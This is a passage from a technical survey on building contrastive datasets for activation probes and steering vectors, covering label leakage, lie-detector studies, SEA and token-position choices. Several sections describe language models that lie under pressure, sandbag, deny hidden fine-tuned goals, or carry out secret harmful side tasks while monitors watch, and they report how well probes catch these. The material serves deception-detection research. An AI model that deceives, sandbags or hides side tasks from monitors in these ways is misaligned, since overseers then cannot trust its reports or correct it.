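The filter solves only half of the problem. Let $b$ be the difference that the behaviour makes to the activations, and $s$ the difference that the two system prompts make whatever the model answers. If the model ignores the malicious instruction in a fraction $q$ of cases and behaves well instead, the mean difference is

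$$v = (1-q)\,b + s$$

With $q = 0.6$, the vector contains 0.4 of the behaviour component and all of the instruction component $s$. Filtering restores the behaviour component to full size but doesn't remove $s$. This is label leakage, where something in the text other than the behaviour reveals which group an example belongs to, and a probe can score well by detecting that instead.

One remedy is to delete the system prompt after the model has answered, and record the activations on the question and answer alone. This removes $s$ from the context. But a malicious answer to a plain question is a text the model would hardly ever produce, so it is back to reading. (An answer is on-policy only in the context that produced it.)

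The other remedy uses the disobedient answers that the filter would throw away. If the model was told to lie ten times and lied six times, the builder can take the difference between the average activations for the six lies and the four truthful answers. All ten have the same instruction, so $s$ cancels. The lies and truthful answers should come from the same questions, though, or the vector may reflect which questions the model tends to lie about.

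### A probe trained on the instruction alone

Some datasets deliberately label each example by its instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested it at length. Both examples in a pair force the model to give the same factual statement as its reply, but their system prompts differ. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers then drop the last five tokens of the reply. A statement about the capital of Australia would be cut to something like "The capital of Australia" under both prompts, without the city. The probe therefore has to learn the instruction's effect on the model, because it can't learn whether the statement is true.

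They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the probes rank lies above truths. *AutoLexSteer* uses the same kind of ranking score to filter its clue lists. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three truths score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine pairings of a lie with a truth, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means that the detector tends to rank truths as more deceptive than lies.

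Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe scored above 0.96 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and on concealed insider trading. Their own probes, on Gemma 2 9B (2024), did much worse with the same prompts. The average AUROC across ten datasets of on-policy answers was 0.689, and the score on sandbagging was 0.518. The highest score was 0.984, on a game close to the probe's training data, in which the model is explicitly told to lie. The lowest was 0.374, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know.

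Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, token positions and layers. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the set of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instruction explained 71.0%. They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, and that different kinds of deception involve different intents. For example, prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697.

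The numbers fit that reading, but they also fit a less favorable one, in which the probe detects pretending. Both default prompts ask the model to pretend, but only one asks it to play a role that a chat model doesn't normally play. The default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer about aircraft software from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Under either reading, anyone who labels by instruction can expect the wording of that instruction to matter more than anything else in the dataset.

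Even when the best prompt for each dataset was chosen after seeing the results, the average score was only 0.797. Probes trained directly on a dataset's on-policy answers scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore separate lies from truths in those nine, though perhaps by some surface feature of each dataset.

### Whether on-policy lies make better lie detectors

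Lies that a model tells under pressure might train a detector better than forced completions and instructions, which may teach it the wrong thing. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project under Anthropic's fellowship programme. They built 12 settings in which models lie, without necessarily being told to, by agreeing with a mistaken user, denying an ability, or defending an answer chosen because of a hidden marker. In most cases they first asked the question neutrally, then checked whether the model contradicted its answer under pressure. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

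They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing. On the types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the untrained model. Combining more datasets didn't help. Sandbagging was nearly impossible to detect after training on other kinds of lie, but a detector trained on denials of one ability did well on lies about chess skill. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like.

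Although the model writes the lies itself, the prompts still reveal whether an example is honest or dishonest. In the chess setting, the honest prompt describes an AI with a rating above 1800, while the dishonest one threatens to delete the AI if its rating exceeds 1200. In the marker setting, a star next to the wrong answer appears only in the dishonest example.

Labelling was also difficult. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, where a model defends its own earlier statements, 46% of the labels were unstable. Some models had changed their answers at random, and others may have believed what they said while playing a role. An answer like "Sydney" in a hand-written pair is easy to label, which is one reason builders still write pairs by hand.

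Hollinsworth and colleagues took the opposite course with their dataset, FIBS, and got much better results. It has 163,016 transcripts, and for most of the models they studied every one of them is off-policy. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a forced reply. For the capital of Australia, that would give four versions:

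| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | Honest |
| Canberra | No | Lie |
| Sydney | Yes | Lie |
| Sydney | No | Honest |

A probe can't infer the label from the city or the word "Yes" alone. It has to combine the two, which means representing whether the reply fits the facts. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. When they included lies generated by other models, they added off-policy rows to the same families so that a probe couldn't predict the label from a text's source. They estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

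The researchers also tested such probes in a harder setting, on agents acting on their own. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated computer tasks, some agents had secret orders to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, the researchers added a question about unrequested or hidden actions and compared the probe's score for a forced "Yes" with its score for a forced "No". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

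Leakage is a concern here too, because the secret orders are instructions and the activations could reflect them. The monitors had no access to the orders. But the negative examples include early steps from the same agents, when the orders were already in their context but they hadn't begun the side task. A probe that detected only the orders would have flagged those steps as well.

Another of their tests used eight versions of one model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Leakage through the text is impossible here because the same denial is a lie from the model that has the goal and true from one that doesn't. Probes trained on FIBS scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last, which was trained to do badly at maths. That score rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the model's hidden behaviour, so the model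 may not have represented its goal without one. The model's own preference between admitting and denying the goal scored about as well as the probes, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908.

These two projects don't show that off-policy lies are better, because neither changed only the source of the completions. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 27 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples at a time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on up to 153,000 examples and got their best results from models several times larger, with far worse results on the smallest models. The projects do show that on-policy completions can't make up for doubtful labels and revealing prompts. They also show that off-policy completions can work for deception if the dataset is large, varied and carefully balanced, which a few hundred typed pairs about capital cities are not.

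### When synthetic text works better

In one case from November 2026, a handful of invented texts worked better than texts the model had written itself. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the maths of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small reasoning model, without training it. Qwen often got stuck repeating the same few lines. Astra edited 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

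*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes an edit to a small model that depended on a contrastive dataset of only eight texts. Astra wrote four short passages of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran them through the small model, averaged the residual stream over each group and took the difference as a "loop direction". It then changed two layers so that they pushed the residual stream in the opposite direction. During development, one version of the edit raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while a random direction gave 12.5%, so most of the gain came from the specific direction used.

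Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this is activation steering under a different name, and that the short synthetic texts were "substantially more effective" than the small model's real outputs. Barry's results suggest that the synthetic texts had a smaller advantage. Barry built a second loop direction from the small model's own reasoning, using a simple repetition detector to label the tokens, and then used the same optimisation method to choose the weight changes for both directions.

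| Qwen3.5-0.8B, % correct | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Direction from the model's own text | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| Direction from Astra's eight texts | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |

Both directions captured most of the benefit. The synthetic one was about four points better at maths and slightly worse at following instructions, which is impressive for eight texts. There are at least two plausible reasons for this. Each synthetic looping passage is paired with a productive one that has the same content, so the subject cancels, whereas in real outputs the loops tend to come later than the productive reasoning and concern whatever the model got stuck on. Looping is also visible in the text, so a model reading a line for the fifth time is in much the same position as one that has just written it for the fifth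 time.

Synthetic text may also be enough to steer some less visible behaviours. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trained a steering method for honesty on 800 synthetic pairs, made by putting one of two contrasting words into template sentences. On Gemma 3 1B, the method scored 6.9 times as high as prompting on a set of everyday moral dilemmas. Clark did not compare the synthetic pairs with on-policy pairs, so the model's own text might have worked better. Steering is easier than detection in this respect, because a steering vector only has to move the model's output in the right direction, while a detector has to recognise the state the model is in when it misbehaves unprompted, which synthetic text may never produce.

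### Choosing a source

A useful test is whether a stranger who saw only the text could label it correctly.

- If so, as with looping, formality or sentiment, closely matched synthetic pairs are the best place to start. They are cheap, and the builder controls everything that could leak.
- If the label depends on what the model believes or is able to do, as with lying, sycophancy and sandbagging, the builder should establish the belief or ability neutrally, apply an incentive, and sample the same prompt until the model has gone both ways. When this yields too few examples, a large off-policy set with clear labels is a better supplement than an instruction to lie.
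- If the model hardly ever shows the behaviour, as with open malice, an instruction may be the only way to get on-policy examples. The builder should then vary its wording, filter the answers with a judge, and compare good and bad answers under the same instruction wherever both exist.
- If the behaviour is common in ordinary use, natural examples avoid most of these problems, and the main expense is labelling them.

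Whatever the training data, the builder should keep some natural examples for testing, even if only a few dozen. Typing "Canberra" and "Sydney" after a question about Australia's capital is enough to study how a model represents a true or false answer. To study lying, the builder needs a model that always outputs "Canberra" when asked plainly but sometimes outputs "Sydney" when the user insists.

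## What neutral prompts are for

Dataset builders add a neutral group to the positive and negative ones mainly because many targets have no opposite. A text about bread has none, for example, whereas "Sydney" is a natural negative for "Canberra". They can also use neutral text to identify which variation in the activations to ignore. One method, Qiu and colleagues' spectral editing of activations (SEA), requires neutral text.

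### Positive minus negative, or positive minus neutral

Suppose that a model has only two dimensions, and that its activations average (3, 1) over truthful answers, (−1, 1) over untruthful ones and (0, 0) over neutral texts. The two possible contrasts are

$$(3,1)-(-1,1)=(4,0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (3,1)-(0,0)=(3,1)$$

Positive minus negative cancels whatever the two groups share, which here is the 1 in second place, while positive minus neutral keeps it. If the neutral text is the question alone, that 1 might represent the presence of an answer, which "Sydney" and "Canberra" have in common. Steering with (3, 1) would push the model towards this shared property as well as towards truthfulness. The shared part can be much larger than in this example. If both groups had a 6 in second place, positive minus neutral would be (3, 6), while positive minus negative would still be (4, 0).

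The positive and negative groups give the size of the gap between them, but the neutral average is needed to show where the model starts. Along the first dimension, the untruthful answers average −1, the neutral texts 0 and the truthful answers 3, so the model starts a quarter of the way from untruthful to truthful. Adding 0.75 times the difference vector (4, 0) to the neutral average brings it level with the truthful answers along this dimension, while adding the whole vector overshoots them.

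The two contrasts also have different effects when subtracted. Subtracting (4, 0) from an activation moves it towards the untruthful answers, but subtracting (3, 1) from the neutral average gives (−3, −1), a point where none of the recorded texts have activations.

What the contrast keeps depends on the kind of neutral text:

| Neutral text | Example | What positive minus neutral keeps besides truthfulness |
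|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | What is the capital of Australia? | The presence of an answer, and the difference between two token positions |
| The prompt with the model's own answer | The same question, with whatever the model replies | Differences in authorship, wording and length |
| The prompt with a reply that avoids the matter | The same question, then "I'd have to look that up." | The naming of a city |
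| An average over other subjects | Many other questions with their answers | Whatever is peculiar to Australia and Canberra |
| Unrelated plain text | A paragraph about pruning roses | The subject, the format and nearly everything else |

For truthfulness, the model's own answer may also be identical to the positive text, as when the model already answers "Canberra", and the difference between their activations is then zero. Using the prompt alone takes the least compute, because attention is causal and a researcher can read the prompt's activation while running the positive demonstration.

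### Targets that have no opposite

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Claude models can report that someone has added a vector to their activations. The experiment needed vectors for 50 words, including "bread", "secrecy" and "volcanoes". For each word, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the residual stream at the last token of the chat template, and subtracted the average over 100 baseline words, such as "desks" and "enigmas". Subtracting this average cancels what such requests have in common, including the template and the phrase "Tell me about". Each baseline word contributes only 1% of the average, so no single one has much effect on the resulting vector.

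The positive side is a single prompt, so it has no such averaging. Anything peculiar to that prompt, such as the word's rarity or token count, stays in the vector. The baseline words are also all nouns, and few of them refer to people. Lindsey also tested verbs, countries and famous people. With this baseline, a vector for "Albert Einstein" would presumably contain whatever separates people from things.

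Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right word in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey reversed the signs of the vectors, they were about as effective at making the model report an injection at a suitable strength, but the words it named followed no pattern. Lindsey notes that the negative of such a vector has "no immediately obvious semantic meaning", which is also the problem with (−3, −1) in the toy example.

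*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied the same recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model detected some concepts far more often than others, and the difference between the mean vectors of these two groups was almost parallel to the first principal component of all 500 vectors (cosine similarity 0.97). That component accounted for 18.4% of the variance. One end of it favours tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other favours tokens such as "confused" and "ambiguous", which the paper interprets as something like confidence. These results suggest that even after a baseline is subtracted, vectors meant to differ only in their subject can also differ substantially in a property that has little to do with any particular subject. A contrast between two concepts that are equally familiar to the model would probably cancel most of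 this difference.

Matching neutral texts to the positive ones, as in a contrast pair, can make the baseline tighter. Shafran and Geva (2026) did this in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* for 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, they had GPT-4.1 mini continue 304 open-ended prefixes twice, once to exemplify the concept and once neutrally. Because the same model wrote both sets from the same prefixes, the effects of model and prefix cancel, leaving the concept and whatever subject matter it brings in. They used the two sets to compute mean differences and train probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

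A direction's capacity is how strongly a small step along it changes the model's output. Mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than probes and 90.4% more than random directions. But a large effect isn't necessarily the intended one. The direction that best promoted a concept changed from one context to another, and where the steering vector was badly aligned with it, steering could make the concept less likely. A better neutral set would not fix this, because the same average would still be used in every context.

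### Neutral text as a record of what to ignore

Sofroniew and colleagues used the average over all the emotions as the baseline for their emotion vectors. They used neutral text separately, because they had found that things unrelated to emotion could influence how strongly the model's activations matched the vectors.

To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on a set of emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. They took as many of the top components as they needed to explain 50% of the variance, then removed them from every emotion vector. With unit-length components $p_1, \dots, p_m$, an emotion vector $v$ becomes

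$$v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{m} (v \cdot p_j)\,p_j$$

If the neutral texts in the toy example varied only along the second dimension, this would turn (3, 1) into (3, 0), which gives the same direction as positive minus negative without using any negative texts.

Projecting out the neutral components works only if the unwanted part of the emotion vector lies along a direction in which neutral texts vary. A property that every story has and no neutral transcript has, such as being fiction, may not show up in those components. Subtracting the average over other emotions removes this property, since those texts are stories too. The projection can also remove some of the emotion signal if emotion lies partly along one of the removed directions.

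The step made only a modest difference. It reduced token-to-token fluctuation somewhat when the researchers used the vectors as probes, but their qualitative findings also held for the raw vectors. They add that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the dataset.

### How SEA turns three sets into an edit

SEA gives the neutral set a larger role. It pairs each neutral activation with the positive and negative activations for the same question to find directions in which they vary together.

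For each of $n$ questions, Qiu and colleagues record three vectors at every layer they intend to edit. The positive activation $h_i^+$ and the negative activation $h_i^-$ are the MLP outputs at the last token of the truthful and the untruthful completion. The neutral activation $h_i$ is the MLP output at the last token of the neutral text. The derivation assumes that each of the three sets averages to zero. It then forms two matrices, known as cross-covariances:

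$$\Omega^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,(h_i^+)^\top \qquad\qquad \Omega^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,(h_i^-)^\top$$

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of $\Omega^+$ is the average product of the $a$-th number in the neutral activation and the $b$-th number in the positive one. It is large and positive if the two numbers tend to be high on the same questions, and close to zero if they are unrelated. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so each matrix has nearly 17 million entries.

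The next step is a singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\Omega^+ = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^\top + \dots$$

Here $u_1$ is a direction for neutral activations and $v_1$ a direction for positive ones, chosen so that the components along them covary as strongly as possible. The singular value $\sigma_1$ is the size of that covariance. The second pair, $u_2$ and $v_2$, is chosen the same way, except that $u_2$ must be perpendicular to $u_1$ and $v_2$ to $v_1$. Later pairs follow the same pattern.

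SEA uses the $u$ directions and discards the $v$ directions because it edits activations that resemble the neutral ones. It keeps the first $k$ of the $u$ directions, where $k$ is the smallest number whose squared singular values add up to at least a chosen share $K$ of the total. If the singular values were 10, 2 and 0.3, their squares would be 100, 4 and 0.09. The first direction would account for 96.1% of the total and the first two for 99.9%, so SEA would keep two directions at the 99.8% threshold that gave the best truthfulness result.

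SEA uses $\Omega^+$ to build a projection $P^+$ that keeps only these top directions. It uses $\Omega^-$ to build a projection $P^-$ that removes the directions that covary most with the untruthful completions and keeps those at the bottom of the list. While the model runs, SEA applies both projections to the MLP output $z$ at every token position in the chosen layers, then adds the results.

If the two matrices happened to share the same $u$ directions, the sum would treat each direction in one of four ways:

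| The direction covaries strongly with | $P^+$ | $P^-$ | Size in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive activations only | Keeps it | Keeps it | Doubled |
| Both | Keeps it | Removes it | Unchanged |
| Neither | Removes it | Keeps it | Unchanged |
| Negative activations only | Removes it | Removes it | Zero |

In real data the two sets of directions only partly coincide, so the effects are mixtures of these.

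The last step rescales the sum so that each coordinate is as large as it was before the edit, measured over all $T$ token positions of the text. For coordinate $i$ at position $t$, with $z^+ = P^+z$ and $z^- = P^-z$, the edited value is

$$\left(z^{+}_{t,i} + z^{-}_{t,i}\right)\times \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{T} z_{s,i}^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \left(z^{+}_{s,i}+z^{-}_{s,i}\right)^2}}$$

This rescaling partly counteracts the projections. If a doubled direction coincided with one of the model's coordinates, the rescaling would halve it again and undo the edit. The edit still has an effect because the directions are mixtures of many coordinates. As printed, the formula also sums over positions that a model hasn't reached yet when it is writing its answer. In multiple-choice tests, where the whole text is available, the edit to the question would depend slightly on the answer that follows it.

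### Two definitions of neutral in one paper

Qiu and colleagues define the neutral activation in two incompatible ways. They first describe a neutral demonstration as a prompt with the model's natural completion, but when they explain how to prepare the activations, they feed in the prompt alone and take the activation at its last token. Both definitions appear in the May 2024 preprint and in the final conference version. In the instructions that accompany the code, they call the third set "base" demonstrations, which doesn't clarify which definition they used.

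Whether the neutral example includes the model's own completion or only the prompt changes which positions the method compares. With the completion, all three activations come from the end of an answer. With the prompt alone, the positive and negative activations come from the end of "Canberra" and "Sydney", while the neutral one comes from the last token before the model's answer. That token (a template token or the colon after "A") is usually the same for every question. The cross-covariance then relates the model's state before an answer to its state after one.

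A relation of that kind can still carry information, since both states depend on the question. But much of what they share is probably the subject, because the text is about Australia both before and after the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Under the other definition, $h_i$ equals $h_i^+$ if the model answers "Canberra" in the same words as the positive demonstration. If this happened on most questions, $\Omega^+$ would be close to the ordinary covariance of the positive activations, and SEA would simply keep the directions in which truthful answers vary most. Chat models usually write longer answers than the ones in the dataset, which avoids this problem but introduces differences in length and style.

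### What the cross-covariance ignores

The assumption that neutral activations average to zero has a surprising consequence. Suppose that every positive activation is its negative partner plus the same fixed vector $c$. This is the ideal case for the mean difference, which equals $c$ exactly. But for the cross-covariance,

$$\Omega^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\,(h_i^- + c)^\top = \Omega^- + \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\Big)c^\top = \Omega^-$$

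The term with $c$ disappears because the neutral activations add up to zero. A small example shows the same thing:

| | Neutral | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Question 2 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 5) |

The mean difference is (0, 5), and a probe could separate positive from negative perfectly using the second number. But both cross-covariances have a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Because the matrices are identical, $P^+$ keeps the top directions and $P^-$ keeps the rest, so adding the two projections gives back the original activation. (The printed indices include the direction at the cut-off in both projections, which would double it.) SEA would therefore leave the model almost unchanged, even though the dataset is perfect for steering with a mean difference.

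The cross-covariance is unaffected by a constant offset between truthful and untruthful activations, so SEA depends on differences in how the two vary from question to question. It is odd that Qiu and colleagues motivate the method with a plot in which truthful and untruthful answers form partly separate clusters, because a constant offset would produce such clusters.

The printed equations don't include a step that subtracts the averages. If an implementation left this out, the offset would enter the matrices, but only in a limited way. Multiplying $\Omega^+$ by any vector $x$ gives

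$$\Omega^+ x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i^+ \cdot x)\,h_i$$

which is a weighted sum of neutral activations. Every direction $u$ with a nonzero singular value is therefore a combination of neutral activations too. The positive and negative completions only determine the weights. So the direction $c$ could not enter the edit unless the neutral activations already contained it, and the offset would merely change how much weight their average direction gets. For this reason the neutral set in SEA is much more than a baseline, and the uncertainty about how Qiu and colleagues recorded it affects every direction the method can use.

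### How far 25 demonstrations can reach

The same equation limits what a small dataset can do. Twenty-five neutral activations span at most 25 directions, so $\Omega^+$ and $\Omega^-$ each have rank (the number of nonzero singular values) at most 25, or at most 24 if the activations actually average to zero. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, $P^+$ therefore keeps at most 25 directions and erases at least 4,071.

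Used alone, such a projection would destroy most of the MLP output. $P^-$ repairs the damage, because it removes only directions that covary with the negative activations, and those lie among the same 25. If $Q^-$ is the projection onto the directions that $P^-$ removes, then

$$P^+z + P^-z = z + P^+z - Q^-z$$

SEA adds to the original activation the part associated with truthful answers and subtracts the part associated with untruthful ones. With 25 demonstrations, the edit is confined to 25 directions, and the other 4,071 stay unchanged until the final rescaling. An edit this small is unlikely to do much damage, which makes it more plausible that so few examples could help.

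Even 2,000 demonstrations span at most 2,000 directions, so $P^+$ alone still erases more than half of the space.

### What SEA achieved on Llama 2 and other models

Qiu and colleagues tested SEA on models from 2023 and early 2024. For truthfulness, they built the projections from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs each question with a factual and a hallucinated response, and evaluated on TruthfulQA. The main score, MC1, is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best answer a higher probability than any other. They got their best result on Llama 2 Chat 7B with 2,000 pairs. They also varied the method to see which parts mattered.

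| Llama 2 Chat 7B on TruthfulQA | MC1 |
|---|---|
| No edit | 36.96 |
| SEA | 39.41 |
| Positive and negative projections reversed | 35.13 |
| Positive projection only | 26.56 |
| Negative projection only | 34.88 |
| Average of the two projections, without rescaling | 35.86 |

The gain of 2.45 points corresponds to about 20 of the benchmark's 817 questions. The reversed version is the most informative control because it uses the same data and the same kind of edit, but with the labels swapped. This reversal lowered the score by nearly two points, so the positive and negative sets must differ in some way beyond a constant offset.

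The positive projection alone did worse than Llama 2 without any chat training, which scored 28.39. That is to be expected from an edit that erases more than half of the directions. Plain averaging probably failed for a related reason, since it halves the size of everything that SEA would leave unchanged. Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging disrupts the correlations between activations.

Results on other measures were less favourable. MC2, which compares the total probability of all correct answers with that of the incorrect ones, rose from 54.68 to 57.15. DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of different layers, scored higher, at 60.84. When the model wrote its own answers, a trained evaluator judged 50.67% of them truthful, up from 47.36%, but the share judged both truthful and informative rose only from 33.29% to 33.66%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of the same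 data did worse on MC1 but reached 42.59% on this combined measure.

The improvement was also much smaller on the other five models. MC1 rose by 0.1 points on Llama 2 70B, by 0.3 on Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2B, by 0.6 on Mistral 7B and by 0.8 on Gemma 7B. Qiu and colleagues chose the settings for Llama 2 7B by cross-validation on TruthfulQA itself, so careful tuning may partly explain its larger improvement.

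BBQ tests for social bias with questions that invite a stereotyped answer although the text supplies the correct one. Linear SEA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 7B on BBQ only from 43.0% to 43.8%. A non-linear version reached 56.2%. It passes every number in the activation through a curved function, edits the transformed values, and converts the result back.

That last conversion is doubtful because the best-performing function, the squared exponential $\exp(-z^2/2\alpha^2)$, gives the same value for 2 and −2, so no inverse can recover the sign. The inverse formula as printed doesn't recover the size either, because it returns $z^2$, which is 4 in both cases. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion loses information. The two functions with true inverses gained less, reaching 48.1% and 46.6%.

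Part of the large gain also came from the model choosing "unknown" less often, which is always wrong on these questions. It chose "unknown" 19.6% of the time before the edit and 8.1% after. But answering more often doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the model also gave fewer stereotyped answers when the correct answer went against the stereotype, down from 52.0% to 42.6%. For comparison, Mistral 7B scored 94.6% without any edit.

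The non-linear edit was costly on unrelated tasks, while the linear one did little harm:

| Llama 2 Chat 7B, score | No edit | Linear edit for truthfulness | Non-linear edit for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.78 | 57.08 | 51.93 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 22.83 | 22.16 | 14.90 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 22.44 | 22.67 | 20.92 |
| MathQA (maths) | 31.69 | 31.36 | 30.05 |
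| MMLU (many subjects) | 46.45 | 46.75 | 45.30 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 51.17 | 49.60 | 56.38 |

On Natural Questions, the model lost about a third of its correct answers. A method that makes a model less biased but also less able to recall facts would be hard to recommend for a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and found that as few as 25 improved results somewhat on both benchmarks, and that larger sets generally did better. They also pooled the truthfulness and bias demonstrations to compute a single pair of projections. The pooled linear edit scored 36.84 on MC1, slightly below the unedited model, while a comparable edit for truthfulness alone scored 38.31. Each behaviour therefore probably needs its own dataset, even when a method could accept a mixture.

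### A later method without a neutral set

More recent work has used SEA as a baseline to improve on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, object that SEA applies the same two projections to every input. The projections remove more from some activations than from others, but their directions stay fixed. If untruthful answers fall into several clusters, one pair of projections can't move each cluster towards a different kind of truthful answer.

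Their alternative groups the positive and negative activations of selected attention heads separately, into two to six clusters each. It then pairs each negative cluster with a positive one so that the difference vectors point in directions as similar as possible. While the model runs, the method compares the current activation with the stored clusters or directions and adds the best-fitting vector.

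They tested the new method on six models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with four established methods, including SEA. The score was the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well just by saying "I don't know". On average, the new method scored 9.9% higher than the best of the methods that treat every input alike, and 23.5% higher in the best case. It needs only positive and negative demonstrations, and uses the activation the model has just computed for the current input instead of a stored neutral set.

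## Choosing the token position to read

A demonstration of 20 tokens gives 20 activations at every layer, and most methods need only one. The builder has to pick a position or combine several. Suppose the question about Australia appears in a chat layout like that of Llama 3.1, with "It's Canberra." as the positive reply and "It's Sydney." as the negative one. These are the candidates:

| Position | Next token to predict | What the vector is likely to hold | Positive minus negative |
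|---|---|---|---|
| "Australia", the last word of the question | The question mark | The country, and perhaps facts about it | Zero |
| The question mark | The first template token | What the user is asking | Zero |
| The marker that opens the reply's header | The word "assistant" | The user's message as a whole | Zero |
| The word "assistant" | The marker that closes the header | Who speaks next | Zero |
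| The marker that closes the header | A newline | Early preparation for the reply | Zero |
| The newline | "It" | How the reply will begin, and in what tone | Zero |
| "'s", just before the answer | The city | The city the model itself would name | Zero |
| "Canberra" or "Sydney" | The full stop | The city, and whether it fits the question | Not zero |
| The final full stop | The end of the reply | Whatever attention has carried over from the reply | Not zero |
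| Average over the reply | | What persists through the reply | Not zero |
| Maximum over the reply | | The highest value of each number, wherever it occurs | Not zero |

The third column is partly guesswork. The model has to predict the next token at every position, so the late layers should hold the information needed for that prediction. But a vector can also hold information that later positions will look up through attention, which may be unrelated to the next token. The marker that opens the header after a user's message can therefore be a very good position to read, even though the next token is always "assistant" and is easy to predict.

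The zeros in the last column are exact for any number of pairs because attention is causal. The same is true of on-policy pairs in which the model answered one prompt both ways. Those answers differ only because of random sampling, so the activations before the first differing token are identical and can't be used to tell which answer followed. To read activations before the reply, the builder needs prompts that differ, such as contrasting instructions.

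### Reading at a different token or at the same one

The residual stream starts as the token's input embedding $e$, and each layer adds its attention output $a_k$ and MLP output $m_k$. The difference between the two halves of a pair at layer $l$ is therefore

$$x_l^+ - x_l^- = (e^+ - e^-) + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left[(a_k^+ + m_k^+) - (a_k^- + m_k^-)\right]$$

At the city token, the first term is the embedding of "Canberra" minus the embedding of "Sydney". This term is present at every layer, regardless of what the model represents about truth. Panickssery and colleagues read activations at the answer letter, where the tokens also differ, so they could always separate the activations by letter. At the full stop, $e^+$ and $e^-$ are equal, so the first term is zero and any remaining difference must have come from the context through attention.

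For two-option questions, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* reads activations at the closing parenthesis after the answer letter. This token is the same in both texts and comes immediately after the letter, so the letter's embedding drops out of the difference. The difference may still contain information about the letter, because attention can copy "A" or "B" into the parenthesis position just as easily as it can copy information about the behaviour. Dataset builders who read at this position therefore still have to balance the letters across the positive and negative prompts.

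Reading at a shared token can also miss the relevant information, which may not be present there. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the common assumption that the full stop in "Boston is in the US." contains all the information about whether the sentence is true. It recommends reading where the statement becomes true or false. It also shows that probes trained on last tokens make confident predictions at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence has claimed anything. The paper concludes that a probe should be able to find the right position, since it isn't known in advance.

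*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes to detect factual errors in models' own replies, at each position from the last token of the question to the end of the reply. The error signal weakened as the reply went on, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again near the end, though not as high. Probes worked better on the last token of the answer than on its first token or the token just before the answer, and about as well on the token just after the answer as on its last token.

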